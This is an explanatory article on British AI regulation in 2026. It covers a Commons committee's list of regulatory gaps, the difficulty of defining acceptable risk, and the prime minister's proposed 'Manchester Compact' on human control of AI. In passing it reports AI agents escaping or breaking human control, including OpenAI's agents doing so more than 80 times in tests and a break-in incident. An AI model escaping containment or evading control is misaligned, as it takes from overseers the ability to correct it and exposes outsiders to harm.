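Britain's AI Security Institute can test models before release if developers agree, but it isn't a regulator. In April 2026 an MP asked about requiring independent safety assessments before anyone develops AI with dangerous offensive capabilities. Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that nearly all AI systems should be regulated at the point of use. Such a rule would not address a model that escapes before anyone outside the company uses it.

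After the break-in, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, Narayan (2026) wrote to a different committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI security risks in October. It heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then from the companies and government officials. In the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its chair, Liam Byrne, said senior officials had admitted that the government hadn't decided how or when to act.

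The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued in *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The first of the ten gaps it lists is the lack of definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. Britain also has no legal right of access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to stop a release. The committee wants stronger controls on containment and on what developers do with models internally.

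It makes sense to put the definitions first. Suppose Parliament fixed everything else on the list, and an inspector learned that Larch 2 had a 4% yearly chance of causing a major blackout. The inspector could stop the release but would have no official basis for deciding whether 4% was too much. Some other reforms would be useful even without a definition. For example, a duty to report incidents would help officials learn from a break-in.

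Agreement on definitions will be hard to reach. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes continuing disagreement about what AI's risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. But Parliament could decide that a 1% yearly chance of a blackout is too much without first settling how likely a blackout is.

The committee suggests Britain may need several approaches at once, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. Taken literally, that duty would be stricter than one of reasonable care, and no developer of a general-purpose model could be sure of meeting it. A workable version would have to state how much risk may remain, which again requires defining acceptable risk.

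British law also has limited reach. The committee notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could keep a dangerous model off its own market, but it couldn't have stopped OpenAI's test.

### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that nations must agree on one principle, that humans always retain control over AI. Burnham wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four guardrails:

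- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

In the transcript *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published by Byrne (2026), Burnham said he had just received a letter from the AI Security Institute. He said the institute believed, with high uncertainty, that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". He added that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may reflect better detection or more willingness to report.

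None of the guardrails specifies how much risk is acceptable. The principle that humans must always retain control, read literally, allows no failures, and OpenAI's agents broke it more than 80 times in tests. Governments may mean something less strict, such as that humans must regain control before anyone outside the company is affected. They would then have to decide how sure a developer must be, before starting a test, that it can regain control in time. The independent experts would also need a standard to check against. If they used each developer's own framework, the compact would have the same weakness as the White House accord.

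Byrne asked whether the companies would accept such principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham, who had spoken to Anthropic, replied that some people in the industry thought intervention was needed, but this does not commit the companies to handing over evidence.

The G20 works by consensus, so the United States and China would both have to agree to the compact. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, so neither country would be obliged to follow it. The AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the group's next meeting, in Miami.

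At home, Burnham will chair a new cabinet committee on AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that the prime minister indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. Meanwhile, the government is pressing ahead with a cybersecurity bill that would require essential services, data centres and some IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The duty would fall mainly on organisations under attack, and it was the organisation under attack that alerted OpenAI in July.
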